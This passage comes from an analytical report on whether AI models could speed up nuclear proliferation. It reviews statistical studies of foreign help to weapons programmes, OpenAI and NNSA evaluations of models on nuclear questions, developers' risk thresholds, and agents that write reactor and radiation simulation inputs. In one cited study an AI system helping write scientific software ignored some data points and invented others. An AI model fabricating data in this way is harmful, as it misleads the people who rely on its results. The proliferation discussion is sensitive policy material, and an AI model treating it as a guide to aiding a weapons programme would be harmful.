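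He repeated the analysis using only the 18 states that had weapons programmes, and again after matching recipients with similar states that had received no help. The ranges below follow from the standard errors he reports.

| Comparison | Yearly risk for recipients, relative to others | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All states | 8.1 times | 2.3 to 28 times |
| States with weapons programmes | 4.4 times | 1.1 to 17 times |
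| Matched states | 12.8 times | 1.7 to 96 times |

The ranges are very wide because only nine states acquired weapons in the period, and with so few events the true uncertainty is probably even larger. Kroenig found that dropping any one of China, Israel or Pakistan from the data didn't change the result, but if he dropped any two, the effect was no longer statistically significant. He notes that this is unsurprising, because only one successful recipient would remain, but it also means the estimate depends on the histories of three countries.

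A state's own industry was even more strongly associated with success. States above Kroenig's threshold for steel production and electricity capacity were about 31 times as likely to succeed in a given year as those below it. Foreign help and domestic capacity probably reinforce each other, though his model does not test for that.

Kroenig's definition of help is a bigger problem than his sample for measuring the value of specialists. One yes-or-no variable covers a resident team of technicians, a set of drawings and a shipment of uranium. The help must also come from a state, so the German engineers who advised Iraq don't count, although they are the closest example of specialists for hire. Espionage doesn't count either, so the Soviet Union is listed as having received no help, despite the information Klaus Fuchs gave it. Kroenig therefore estimated the combined effect of several kinds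 of state help, and advice was only one of them.

His classification is also sometimes hard to follow. He discusses Egypt as a state that failed because suppliers turned it down, but he lists it as a recipient of French reprocessing help in 1980.

### Does civil cooperation matter too?

Ordinary civil cooperation spreads nuclear knowledge much more widely than secret transfers do. Under Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower announced in 1953, the United States helped other countries with reactors, training and research. Hymans (2023) recounts that many people came to blame Atoms for Peace for spreading the capacity to build weapons after India's nuclear test in 1974 and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991.

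Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) supports this criticism with a statistical analysis of more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000 and brief case studies of India and Pakistan. Countries that received peaceful assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes and to complete them, especially if they also faced security threats. He concluded that even training nuclear scientists makes proliferation more likely. If he is right, general competence matters as well as specialised secrets, because trained people can move from one project to another.

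Kroenig, by contrast, found that states that received help with building research or power reactors were, if anything, less likely to acquire weapons. He suggests that states may have accepted civil help in exchange for giving up the weapons option, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty intended. He was also one of the scholars who replied to Fuhrmann in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010).

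The two analyses differ in what they count. Fuhrmann includes agreements on training and exchanges as well as reactors, and he studies whether countries start a weapons programme as well as whether they succeed. A country might also sign many agreements because it is already considering a weapon, so the cooperation could be a result of interest in the bomb as much as a cause.

Miller's findings are less alarming. He finds that countries with nuclear power reactors, either running or under construction, were not significantly more likely than others to seek weapons, or to succeed if they did. He counts 28 countries that had energy programmes between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued weapons. The energy programme came before the weapons programme in only five countries, and only one of these, Argentina, already had a power reactor operating. Historians disagree about whether Argentina wanted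 a bomb.

Miller argues that politics cancels out the technical advantage a state gains from the skills a civil programme teaches. A state with reactors draws scrutiny from inspectors and intelligence agencies, and it depends on foreign fuel and equipment that suppliers can cut off. His study doesn't directly refute Fuhrmann's, because a country can sign cooperation agreements without building a power station. But it is a good reason not to assume that a gain in capability raises the chance of a bomb by the same amount.

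### Who asks for help?

All these studies face a selection problem because states that seek or receive help differ from those that don't. Suppose that strong states would succeed 60 percent of the time without help and weak ones 20 percent, and that help raises any state's chance by 10 percentage points. If only the weak states get help, they succeed 30 percent of the time, still half as often as the strong states. Anyone who simply compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that help reduces the chance of success.

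A simple comparison can also overstate the effect of help. Other research by Kroenig found that suppliers tend to help states with which they share an enemy. Such a state may be unusually determined to get the bomb, and might have succeeded without help. Kroenig's estimate fell from 8.1 to 4.4 when he looked only at states with weapons programmes, as one would expect if determination explained part of the effect, but the two ranges overlap so much that the fall may mean nothing.

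To reduce the problem, Kroenig matched recipients with non-recipients that were similar in the characteristics he measured, such as wealth and industrial capacity. The two groups may still differ in characteristics nobody measured, and the case studies suggest that two of these, competent management and determination, matter a great deal.

The type of regime is a further complication. Way and Weeks (2012) found that the type of authoritarian rule in a country is strongly related to whether it pursues nuclear weapons. Montgomery writes that personalist regimes, in which power lies more with one leader than with institutions, seem to pursue the bomb more often but succeed less often, except for military ones. Such leaders may also find it especially attractive to buy a short cut. Libya could therefore have failed because the kind of regime that tries to buy a programme is also less likely to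 succeed, and not because what it bought was useless.

### Can help slow a programme down?

Montgomery argues that help often fails and can even make a programme slower than it would have been without it. He chooses the Khan network as his example because assistance should have worked there.

Montgomery follows a technology through several stages. A recipient gets access to it, then has to make it work and fit it into the rest of the programme, while other governments try to contain the damage. Imported technology is designed around the materials, industry and staff of the country it came from, so it may suit the recipient badly. The recipient may abandon a simpler project of its own to adopt it, then depend on foreign suppliers for things it can't make. He believes this happened in Pakistan, where switching to Khan's plans forced the programme to change its other enrichment plans.

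Montgomery's argument also rests on how other governments reacted. Because the network served several customers, its discovery exposed all of them. American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya, and they penetrated the network before helping to shut it down. What they learned also helped sabotage Iran's enrichment programme, and governments tightened their export controls. Montgomery concludes that the spread of this technology ended up slowing proliferation.

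Montgomery is more persuasive about the mechanisms than about the overall effect. To know that help slowed Libya or Iran, we would have to know how fast they would have gone alone. He says that those who seek help are often the least able to use it. If so, they would probably have been slow anyway, and their slowness is not evidence that the help delayed them. Pakistan is a better example of help causing delay, because it had a project of its own to abandon, but it is now a nuclear-armed state.

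Wilson Center's *Alexander H. Montgomery* presents a broader version of his view, which is that every country since the Manhattan Project has taken longer than the United States did to build a nuclear weapon because nuclear ideas and equipment are hard to transfer. Another explanation is that no later programme had comparable resources, since the United States was the world's richest country and was fighting a world war.

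Kroenig and Montgomery reach different conclusions, but both think tacit knowledge matters and that imported plans are hard to use without it. Kroenig's successful recipients had teachers on site or trained abroad, and were able to learn from them, while Montgomery's failed recipients had shipments and documents. These cases support the view that experienced people help a capable recipient a great deal and that purchases help a weak one much less, though with so few cases this remains a judgement.

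### An adviser with no hands

Khan's customers had documents they did not fully understand and few people to explain them. A language model could explain such documents to every engineer on the staff at once, at any hour. No supplier government could withdraw it the way the Soviet Union withdrew its advisers from China.

A language model would probably not have rescued Libya's nuclear programme. Its explanations might have eased the shortage of know-how on Khan's list, but they would not have provided the infrastructure or the experienced workforce, or made Gaddafi's government better at running a large project. Iraq is a more worrying comparison because its programme had thousands of staff and was paying outsiders for advice. Good answers might have saved a programme like that some time, if its staff could recognise which answers were good.

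A visiting technician notices things that nobody thought to mention, while a model depends on what its users describe or the data they give it. It learns what to ignore from written accounts, which tend to leave out failures. A.Q. Khan's customers could not easily tell that his plans were poor, and a team with no experienced members might likewise accept a model's bad advice.

A model's lack of suppliers is a more obvious limit, since it cannot deliver equipment or introduce anyone who can. But Khan's suppliers also exposed his customers. Advice involves no shipment to intercept, and governments may look in the wrong place when a programme doesn't take the form they expect. Miller describes a 1983 CIA report that found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and assumed that Iraq would first need a reactor from abroad.

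Montgomery expects new technologies, including AI, to have little net effect on proliferation, because they face the same obstacles as centrifuges did and provoke similar reactions. The organisational obstacles do apply to AI, since giving scientists a chatbot won't make their leader better at managing them. Other parts of his argument apply less well. Khan sold every customer much the same technology, whether or not it suited them, whereas a model can adapt its advice to the workshop and staff a team already has. Such a team would have less reason to abandon a project within its abilities, and would depend less on foreign suppliers who might expose it.

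## What have developers and governments found when they tested models?

Researchers can partly test whether a model gives good technical advice on nuclear matters. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published results from two rounds of tests on nuclear topics, but they are now old. They appear in its system cards, which are documents that developers release with a model to describe its abilities and risks. US government specialists have tested Anthropic's Claude models in a classified setting, and those results are secret.

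### OpenAI's tests of 2024 and early 2025

The first round of testing was on o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI (2024) gave it 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering that emphasized subjects relevant to non-proliferation, and another 87 questions that required expert and tacit knowledge, connections between fields, or extra calculation. Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer at MIT, wrote both sets. OpenAI also recruited nine specialists in nuclear and radiological subjects to question the model in open-ended conversation.

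The second round concerned deep research, a tool that searches the web over many steps and writes up what it finds. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) covers the same two question sets but lists no new conversations with nuclear specialists.

| Test | o1, December 2024 | Deep research, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 222 questions on nuclear engineering | 20% above GPT-4o, an earlier model | 3% above o1 |
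| 87 questions on expert and tacit knowledge | 70% correct | 74% correct |
| Conversations with nine specialists | 32 rated Low risk, 10 rated Medium | Not among the tests listed |

The models answered each multiple-choice question 32 times, and OpenAI graded the most common answer. On the harder set, the difference between 70 and 74 percent is about three questions. If the 87 questions are a sample of all the questions Hecla might have asked, the margin of error on the higher score is roughly nine points either way. OpenAI warns that its error estimates can be too narrow for very small sets, because they account for variation in the model's answers but not in the choice of questions.

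The small gains can't be attributed to web browsing alone, because deep research also used a newer underlying model, an early version of o3. OpenAI does not separate the two effects for the nuclear questions. It does for an unpublished set of biology questions about tacit knowledge, where browsing added 4 points. The nuclear questions were also unpublished, so deep research could not look up the answers. Access to published answers can raise a browsing tool's score. On public hacking exercises at university level, deep research's success rate fell from 57 to 39 percent once OpenAI excluded attempts in which it had found hints or solutions online.

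The conversations are more informative than the exams because a specialist can notice a vague answer and press for detail. The nine specialists used a version of o1 without safety training, so refusals did not hide what it could do. They rated each conversation Low, Medium, High or Critical. They initially rated four High, but after more specialists reviewed those four, the final ratings were all Low or Medium. OpenAI describes a second review only for conversations rated High or Critical, so the procedure could correct a false alarm but not a Low rating wrongly given to a dangerous conversation.

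The sample of 42 conversations is also small. If it were random, finding none at High would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 7 percent. The result is somewhat more reassuring than that figure suggests because the specialists were looking for problems, but nine people can try only a limited number of approaches.

OpenAI gave the released version of o1 an overall rating of Low for nuclear and radiological risk, and noted that this version had refused all the Medium and High prompts. The rating therefore describes the model together with its protections. The ten Medium conversations are a better guide to the risk from a user who gets past the refusals. On the exam of expert knowledge, o1 scored about the same with refusal training as without it.

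In both rounds OpenAI concluded that the released model "cannot meaningfully assist in the development of radiological or nuclear weapons". It cautioned that it had used no classified US information and so could not properly assess some steps of weapons development. It wrote that a comprehensive evaluation would require the US Department of Energy. In the 2025 card it added that fissile material and the plants that make it are tightly controlled, expensive and hard to conceal, an argument that is less reassuring about a state that already has a plant.

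### Why the scores do not measure uplift

OpenAI tested the model without a human user, so the scores don't show how often people succeed with the model or without it, the two rates needed to measure uplift. OpenAI reports no human scores on the nuclear questions, so a reader cannot tell whether a graduate student with a good library would have scored 40 percent or 90 percent. It did test people on its biology questions about tacit knowledge, where the median expert scored 57 percent and the experts' consensus answers scored 80 percent. OpenAI calls deep research's 3 percent advantage over o1 "uplift", but that figure only compares one model with another.

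Multiple choice also makes the task easier. If each question had four options, blind guessing would score 25 percent, and a model that knew about 65 percent of the answers and guessed the rest would score 74 percent. More importantly, Hecla had already found a problem and stated it clearly. An engineer whose machine has stopped working may not know what to ask, and an exam doesn't test whether a model could help the engineer work that out.

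The label "tacit knowledge" is slightly misleading for written test questions, because skill that text conveys poorly does not fit into a written question and answer. These questions test facts that practitioners know and outsiders rarely come across. A high score is useful information about a model, but it does not mean that the model can replace practice.

Real projects also depend on many answers being right together. A model that is right 74 percent of the time on each of ten independent questions will get all ten right only about 5 percent of the time. A competent team would do better because it would catch some of the mistakes, but a team that could not catch any would do about that well. The same model could therefore help one team substantially and lead another into a series of expensive errors.

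The exams also covered a different problem from the one a state faces in making fissile material. OpenAI says the 87 questions fall into nine topics, though it lists ten. Most of the topics concern radiological devices, theft or illicit purchase of radioactive sources, and sabotage. One is the development of enrichment technology, and none is reprocessing. A model could score well overall but be poor at the part that matters most for the fuel cycle, or the reverse.

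A recent example from biology shows that models with similar test scores may not be equally useful on a longer job. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports that the model matched or slightly beat Anthropic's stronger Claude Mythos 5 on several automated biology tests. Anthropic then gave both models 24 hours to plan and carry out a protein-design project by themselves. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. Opus 5 delivered 17 in one attempt and none in the other, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. Three runs of one project are weak evidence about which model is better.

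Exams are better at ruling out danger than at establishing it, because a model that fails basic questions on enrichment would be a poor adviser to an enrichment programme, but a model that passes might still be a poor one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, makes the same point about OpenAI's evaluations in general. By late 2024, o1 was already scoring too well on nuclear questions for the exams to rule out much danger.

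Experiments with people would come closer to measuring uplift, but developers had run hardly any, and none in their nuclear tests. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI developers, lists only one controlled trial, by Anthropic, on biology. It lists none for Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, OpenAI or the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. OpenAI had run a small, similar exercise for o1, in which six biology experts used the model for a week and all found it more useful than the internet alone.

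### What NNSA has tested and disclosed

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, maintains the American nuclear weapons stockpile and employs people who know secrets that OpenAI's testers lacked. It began testing Claude in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported later that year that NNSA staff were "red teaming" Claude 3 Sonnet (deliberately trying to get harmful output from it). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model (one of the most capable available) in a top secret environment. The pilot was to run until February 2025 and include the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

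In a classified environment, testers can ask about classified subjects without exposing their questions, and they can recognise correct answers. NNSA staff can check a model's confident answer about a secret step in weapons development against what the government has learned from decades of building and testing weapons, while an outside specialist may have no way to know whether it is right.

Anthropic did not disclose the pilot's findings, citing the sensitivity of the work, but told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, a later account of the partnership, says that NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Claude models and that the evaluations were continuing. It gives no results and does not say how many people took part, which questions they asked, whether they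 compared Claude with a library or a human adviser, or how often its answers worried them.

NNSA drew on its red teaming to write a list of indicators that help distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. It prepared the list at a level of classification that allowed Anthropic to use it, and Anthropic built a classifier from it. The list has been described publicly in outline, but the indicators are not public. The list's existence suggests that NNSA learned something about what a dangerous conversation would look like, but it does not suggest that Claude had given dangerous answers.

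Anthropic's later account suggests that this testing partnership survived the change of president in January 2025. Axios had asked beforehand whether such partnerships would.

### System cards and other government testers

System cards have given nuclear risk very little space and do not routinely report what NNSA found, even in general terms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, concludes that the model does not cross the company's CBRN-4 threshold, an upper level of concern about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its section on radiological and nuclear risks shares a single page with the chemical section and the start of the biological one, while the biological results take up about ten pages. Almost all the published evidence behind the conclusion is therefore biological.

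Anthropic was not fully confident in that conclusion. It wrote that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult" because the model was approaching or exceeding the levels in its own tests. Without nuclear results, outsiders cannot tell whether the model was also approaching or exceeding such levels on nuclear questions.

By July the thresholds no longer included a nuclear part. In the card for Opus 5, Anthropic measures the model against thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for the risks of autonomous AI, and the table of contents lists no nuclear section. Anthropic had revised its safety policy earlier in the year, and in its first Risk Report under the revised policy it says that it concentrates on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". NNSA's testing may still be going on, since Anthropic could continue it without reporting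 it in the cards.

Nuclear work could still come under one of Anthropic's remaining thresholds, which covers systems that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that affect international security, such as weapons development. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 had not reached this threshold, but its evidence came from AI research, where the model was not close to replacing the company's own scientists and engineers. A model that falls well short of automating a research team could still give a nuclear programme useful help.

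Other government bodies have tested models for national security risks. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test their models before release. The institute and its British counterpart tested o1, but OpenAI did not include their results in the model's system card. The card for Opus 4.6 lists work by CAISI under biology and cyber security. The card for Opus 5 reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute of the model's hacking ability and of whether it behaves as intended. Either government may also have asked nuclear questions, but neither Opus card has a heading for such questions.

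This division of labour makes some sense, because CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, whereas nuclear secrets belong to the Department of Energy. In October 2024 President Biden signed a memorandum that called on the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI systems in classified settings. This assigned nuclear testing to the people best able to do it, but in a setting where the public is least likely to learn the results.

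### How developers rank the risk

OpenAI ran its early tests under a policy that treated nuclear risk as part of a single CBRN category. In April 2025 it split that category. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists biological and chemical capabilities, cyber security, and AI self-improvement as "tracked" categories. OpenAI sets thresholds for these, tests each major release, and requires protections before it releases a model that crosses a threshold. It moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a "research" category, which has no thresholds but for which OpenAI promises to study the threat, develop better tests and share summaries where feasible.

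OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do using older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI does not go through the five criteria for nuclear risk one by one, but its explanation points mainly to measurability. It says that a working weapon requires considerable, classified expertise, that the physical barriers are large, and that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the change, describes the tracked categories as areas where the company already has mature evaluations.

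So the change of category was not a finding that nuclear risk is low, but it does mean that a risk that is hard to measure now gets less routine measurement. In its other categories, OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence, according to its governance framework. Anthropic has done the same with biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI says it cannot rule much out for nuclear weapons either, but it has no threshold for them, so it cannot take the same approach.

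Developers worry that a person with ordinary training could cause a biological catastrophe with modest equipment, so a lack of knowledge is much of what prevents one. A nuclear proliferator needs much more than knowledge, as Libya's failure showed. This difference justifies giving biology priority, but it is a weaker reason for having no nuclear threshold at all.

OpenAI's definition of the nuclear capability is better than the capability's place in the ranking suggests. It covers any model that could "significantly accelerate the development of or access to a nuclear threat" without detection. That would include help to a state's engineers, the kind that matters most for the fuel cycle. The equivalent High threshold for biology concerns help to novices, measured against the tools available in 2021. That fixed date prevents a developer from including last year's models in the baseline. The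 nuclear definition also refers to a counterfactual but gives no date.

OpenAI wrote its May 2026 governance framework to comply with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. The framework explicitly lists nuclear risk among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. It also sets a lower bar for harm than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It includes any incident with more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage, while the Preparedness Framework is about thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

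But the three tiers of CBRN capability in the governance framework barely cover nuclear threats. The lowest tier includes models that give experts minor uplift or lower barriers for them. The middle tier covers models that help novices create known biological or chemical threats. The top tier covers models that help experts develop new biological threats of the highest danger, or that produce a biological threat without human help. A model that saved a centrifuge team a year of work would not meet the definition of either upper tier. OpenAI acknowledges that it mainly builds protections against biological and chemical threats and repeats its earlier reasons for studying nuclear threats separately.

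Anthropic has a threshold, used only for chemical and biological weapons, that would suit nuclear risk better. The test is whether a well-funded team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists. A shortage of such people slowed several past nuclear programmes. Anthropic could apply the same test to the work of enrichment engineers, though it would need NNSA or a similar body to judge the result.

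### Can a model reveal secrets it never learned?

Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, is the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. She regards Anthropic's promise that Claude will not help anyone build a nuclear weapon as a magic trick and "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so a classifier to stop Claude from revealing nuclear secrets is pointless if it never had access to them.

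She was criticizing the classifier, but her argument also applies to testing. If NNSA asked Claude for secrets and did not get them, it may have learned only that the training data did not contain them, which everyone already expected. A company could then present that result as evidence of safety.

She is right that a model cannot supply a measurement it was never given, and the specialists who reviewed the Livermore design relied on data that had never been public. But governments also classify some combinations of public facts. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?*, an article from a technology policy centre about AI and American nuclear secrecy law, describes the case of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work. The episode shows that officials regard a combination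 of public sources as potentially sensitive even when each source is harmless. It is not evidence that the device would have worked, because nobody built it.

Models combine sources well. When OpenAI had experts in biology and chemistry probe o1, they found that it could effectively synthesise the published literature on modifying and creating threats. They did not find that it gave significant help, beyond existing resources, in designing new threats that would work. It is reasonable to expect something similar in the nuclear field, where a model may save a reader a great deal of searching but still fail on problems the literature doesn't cover.

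Models can also draw on more sources than Khlaaf's argument implies. OpenAI says it trained o1 partly on paywalled content and specialised archives, which are not secret but which most people cannot easily read. Deep research can search the web and read files that a user supplies. A customer of a network like A. Q. Khan's could now have a model read the documents it had bought, even if the developer had never seen them.

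The objection is strongest for weapon design, where experts can draw on decades of secret tests that nobody else has access to. It is weaker for the fuel cycle if Kemp is right that a basic centrifuge now depends mostly on ordinary engineering. A test that concentrated on whether Claude would disclose classified facts could miss more mundane help that would be useful to an enrichment programme. Because NNSA's questions are secret, outsiders can't tell how much attention it gave to each kind of help.

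Khlaaf's argument also implies a limit to these tests that her critics should accept. A state with its own nuclear records can train a model on them, and we would learn nothing about that model from finding no dangerous capability in Claude.

### What outsiders can infer from results they cannot see

Outsiders know that NNSA tested Claude, that Anthropic kept releasing more capable models, and that it added a nuclear classifier. Whether this should make them more or less worried depends on how likely the same events would have been under different findings. In the usual form,

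odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if testers found serious help) ÷ P(evidence if they did not).

NNSA would keep a serious finding secret, and it would probably keep a reassuring one secret too, because a list of what a model got wrong can also be informative. If NNSA is equally likely to stay silent in both cases, its silence is not evidence for either.

The classifier provides a little more evidence. Suppose someone initially puts the chance of a serious finding at 10 percent. They think Anthropic would have kept releasing models and added a classifier with probability 0.6 after a serious finding, and 0.5 otherwise, since a cautious company might build one anyway. Their estimate then rises to about 12 percent. These figures are invented, and someone who thinks a serious finding would have stopped the releases would lower their estimate instead. But unless the two probabilities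 are very different, the public facts barely change the estimate.

Public statements of concern are also hard to interpret. In October 2024, Anthropic wrote that it was "substantially closer" to the real risks in cyber security and CBRN that it had predicted a year before. NNSA had been testing Claude for about six months by then, but the statement isn't evidence of what those tests found, because progress in biology or hacking alone could explain it.

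The public has mostly heard about NNSA's judgement from Anthropic, which decides what to publish about its own product. Axios noted that AI companies were competing for government contracts at the time. NNSA's judgement is more valuable than the company's because the agency does not sell models. Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, told Axios that the agency's expertise was "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation". That is very likely true, and it means that few people can check the agency's work.

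A developer can publish some test results while keeping the details secret. Nine specialists tested o1 and produced ratings on a four-level scale, and OpenAI published how many conversations fell at each level without revealing what anyone had asked. Readers can see the weaknesses in those ratings and allow for them, but they cannot do this with NNSA's tests, which may have been much better.

Secret results also go out of date without the public noticing. The two models named in public accounts of NNSA's pilot, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024. If the agency had published a report that it found no problem with them, readers in late 2026 would know to discount it because of its age. Officials with clearance can ask NNSA which models it has tested since.

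## Can models do nuclear engineering work, or only answer questions about it?

Researchers in civil nuclear energy publish their tests of language models, including the failures, so outsiders can check much more of their work than of NNSA's. Some of these tests are exams. *NuclearQAv2* (2026) is a collection of questions and answers on nuclear engineering, and *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) uses the exam that American reactor operators must pass. These exams have the same weaknesses as OpenAI's multiple-choice tests. A more useful test is whether a model can produce something that would take an engineer days, and the best-studied example is the input to a simulation.

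### What reactor simulations are for

Engineers use computer programs to predict how a reactor will behave if a pump fails, because they can't build a reactor just to test this. Some programs calculate temperatures, pressures and coolant flows, and others calculate how radiation passes through fuel, shielding and detectors. Designers use the results to compare options, and regulators use them when deciding whether a plant is safe enough to license.

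Each calculation needs an input file that describes the system's shape, materials and starting conditions and lists the quantities the program should report. To write one, an analyst collects numbers from drawings, reports and spreadsheets, settles contradictions between them, fills gaps by judgement and puts everything into the program's notation. For a complex system this can take days to weeks, according to *AutoSAM* (Abulawi, Ndum and colleagues, 2026).

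An agent connected to the simulation program can take over much of this work. It drafts an input file from a description of the problem, usually using the manual, and runs it. If the program stops with an error message, the agent corrects the file and tries again until the calculation finishes or it reaches its limit on attempts. The program does the physics, so the model doesn't have to work out the answer itself, but the input file must describe the right problem.

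### From a workshop to working agents

In May 2025, 14 teams of experts at Oak Ridge National Laboratory spent a day trying ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other models on their own research problems. Almeldein, Alnaggar and colleagues report in *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy* (2025) that the models were good at summarising literature, finding gaps in it and planning. One team got a complete experimental programme with a budget. But no team finished with production-ready code, and teams that relied on restricted simulation programs couldn't get a working input file however often they rephrased the request. The models also gave wrong values and faulty citations.

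The trial lasted only one day, and the models it tested are now old. Later researchers gave newer models the manuals, let them run the software, and got much better results.

*PHITSBench* (Ji and Boriskina, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on a program that simulates how radiation travels through matter. The program and its documentation are not widely available on the public web, so the model had probably learned little about them in training. Of the 282 tasks, 65 required the model to change a working input file, 131 to repair a file that the researchers had deliberately broken, and 86 to write a complete file from a description in plain English. A file passed if it ran and its results closely matched those of a reference file.

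Without any documentation, the model succeeded at 95 percent of the changes and 70 percent of the repairs. Writing a complete file was much harder, and success there depended on what else the model was given.

| What the model had | Complete files that succeeded, out of 86 |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 0 |
| The manual | 28 (33%) |
| The manual and a catalogue of the program's rules | 49 (57%) |
| Both, and the ability to run the program, in the researchers' own agent | 57 (66%) |
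| Both, and the ability to run the program, in a general-purpose coding agent | 63 (73%) |

Most of the improvement came from giving the model more information. When the researchers let it reason for longer with the same documents, it succeeded at only three more tasks. A language model had extracted the catalogue, about 7,300 lines long, from the program's source code, and an expert had then corrected and expanded it. Nobody corrected the agents while they worked, but preparing the catalogue had taken considerable human skill. A user with neither the documents nor the expert would get results like those in the first row.

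Idaho National Laboratory found a similar pattern with a simulation framework that engineers use for reactors and many other systems. *MOOSEnger* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 requests for simulation inputs in eight areas. On its own, GPT 5.2 wrote inputs that ran for 10 of the requests. With a tool that supplied documentation, checked each draft and returned the errors, it succeeded on 179. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model that users can run on their own computers, went from 0 to 153 with the same tool, far more than GPT 5.2 managed without it.

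Those counts include every input that ran, even if its results were wrong. To test accuracy, Li and colleagues gave the smaller model ten problems with known mathematical solutions. Eight inputs ran and gave accurate enough results, and the other two failed to run. Eight successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate of about 44 to 97 percent. The researchers had written out each problem in full, including the equations, so the model didn't have to decide what to calculate.

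People did more of the work in the study by Abulawi and colleagues, from Texas A&M University and Argonne National Laboratory. Their agent prepared inputs for four civil cases, from a single pipe to the main cooling loop of an experimental reactor. In the two harder cases, it extracted 45 of the 51 items it needed from report text and all 37 it needed from diagrams. It filled in missing values and labelled them as assumptions. A person could review the extracted data before the agent wrote the final file. The user then ran the program by hand and reported any errors to the agent. All four inputs ran, and the results followed the trends an engineer would expect. The researchers did not compare the agent with human analysts, and four cases are too few to estimate a success rate.

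The simulation program in that study is closed and licensed, so it is largely missing from models' training data. The agent worked from the user guide and theory manual instead. Khlaaf's objection about training data therefore carries little weight for an organisation that has such documents.

These experiments suggest that agents can replace some of an analyst's labour cheaply. Ji and Boriskina estimate that their agents cost 13 to 82 cents per task. The experiments do not measure uplift, because none of them compares people working with and without the agent.

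### Calculations that run but are wrong

Ji and Boriskina examined the 29 complete files that their own agent got wrong and found that 25 of them ran. The most common fault, in 19 of the 29, was that the agent set the program to record the wrong thing, for example by choosing the wrong particles, units or energy range. One request was to count ionisation and similar events, but the agent left out a setting, so the program produced a valid count of nuclear reactions instead.

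*An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) calls such mistakes "silent" errors. "Loud" errors stop the calculation, so the agent can detect and try to correct them. In one task that simulated the movement of atoms, human experts found silent errors in all five runs of a basic version of the agent, although the results would have looked plausible to a user.

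Letting a model run the program and read the error messages mostly removes the errors that stop a file from running. With the manual and catalogue alone, GPT-5.4 failed on 37 complete files, of which 23 did not run and 14 ran but gave wrong results. When Ji and Boriskina's agent could run the program, only 4 files did not run, but 25 ran and gave wrong results. The agent had more successes overall, 57 instead of 49, but the share of wrong results among the files that ran rose from 22 to 30 percent. A user who trusted every calculation that finished would therefore have been misled more often by the agent. Some of the wrong results were near misses, though a near miss can still matter in a safety calculation.

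The repair process also introduced mistakes. Four of the agent's 29 failures were tasks that the model had completed correctly without running the program. The agent changed something that was already right while dealing with an unrelated warning.

Invented data can be just as hard to spot. In *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026), an AI system helping to write scientific software ignored some data points and made up others. It also copied a mistake from the scientific paper it was working from, which had left out part of a calculation. The agent that Abulawi and colleagues built also supplied values it had not found, but it labelled them, so a reviewer knew which ones to check.

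An input file may match a reference file and still give physically wrong results, because the reference file may be wrong too. To check for this, Ji and Boriskina gave the general-purpose coding agent four standard problems from outside their test and compared its results with established reference data. Three of the results agreed. The fourth, for how quickly lead weakens a beam of gamma rays, was 14 percent too low because the agent had counted radiation that scattered inside the lead as well as radiation that passed straight through.

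An error of this kind grows with the thickness of the material, because the beam weakens exponentially:

share of the beam that gets through = exp(−coefficient × thickness).

If the lead reduces the direct beam to one thousandth of its intensity, a calculation using a coefficient 14 percent too low would give almost three thousandths. Ji and Boriskina rightly describe the discrepancy as a modelling choice, since the program correctly calculated what the agent told it to, but the user would still have had the wrong number.

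The tests that agents write for their own code are weak protection against errors. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined agents writing programs for finite element analysis, which is commonly used to calculate quantities such as stress and heat flow. It concludes that passing an agent's own tests is not enough to show that its numbers are correct, and recommends independent checks. An agent that has misunderstood a problem may well repeat the misunderstanding in its tests.

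Results can also vary between runs of the same task. *Generating a simple silicon detector simulation with an open-weight large language model* (2026) ran the same request 50 times. The model's simulation matched the reference in 21 runs, even though the system was designed to tell the model how close each attempt came. The request was also used while the tools were being developed, so the success rate may be lower for new requests. Most of the studies above ran each task only once.

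### Experts and novices see different results

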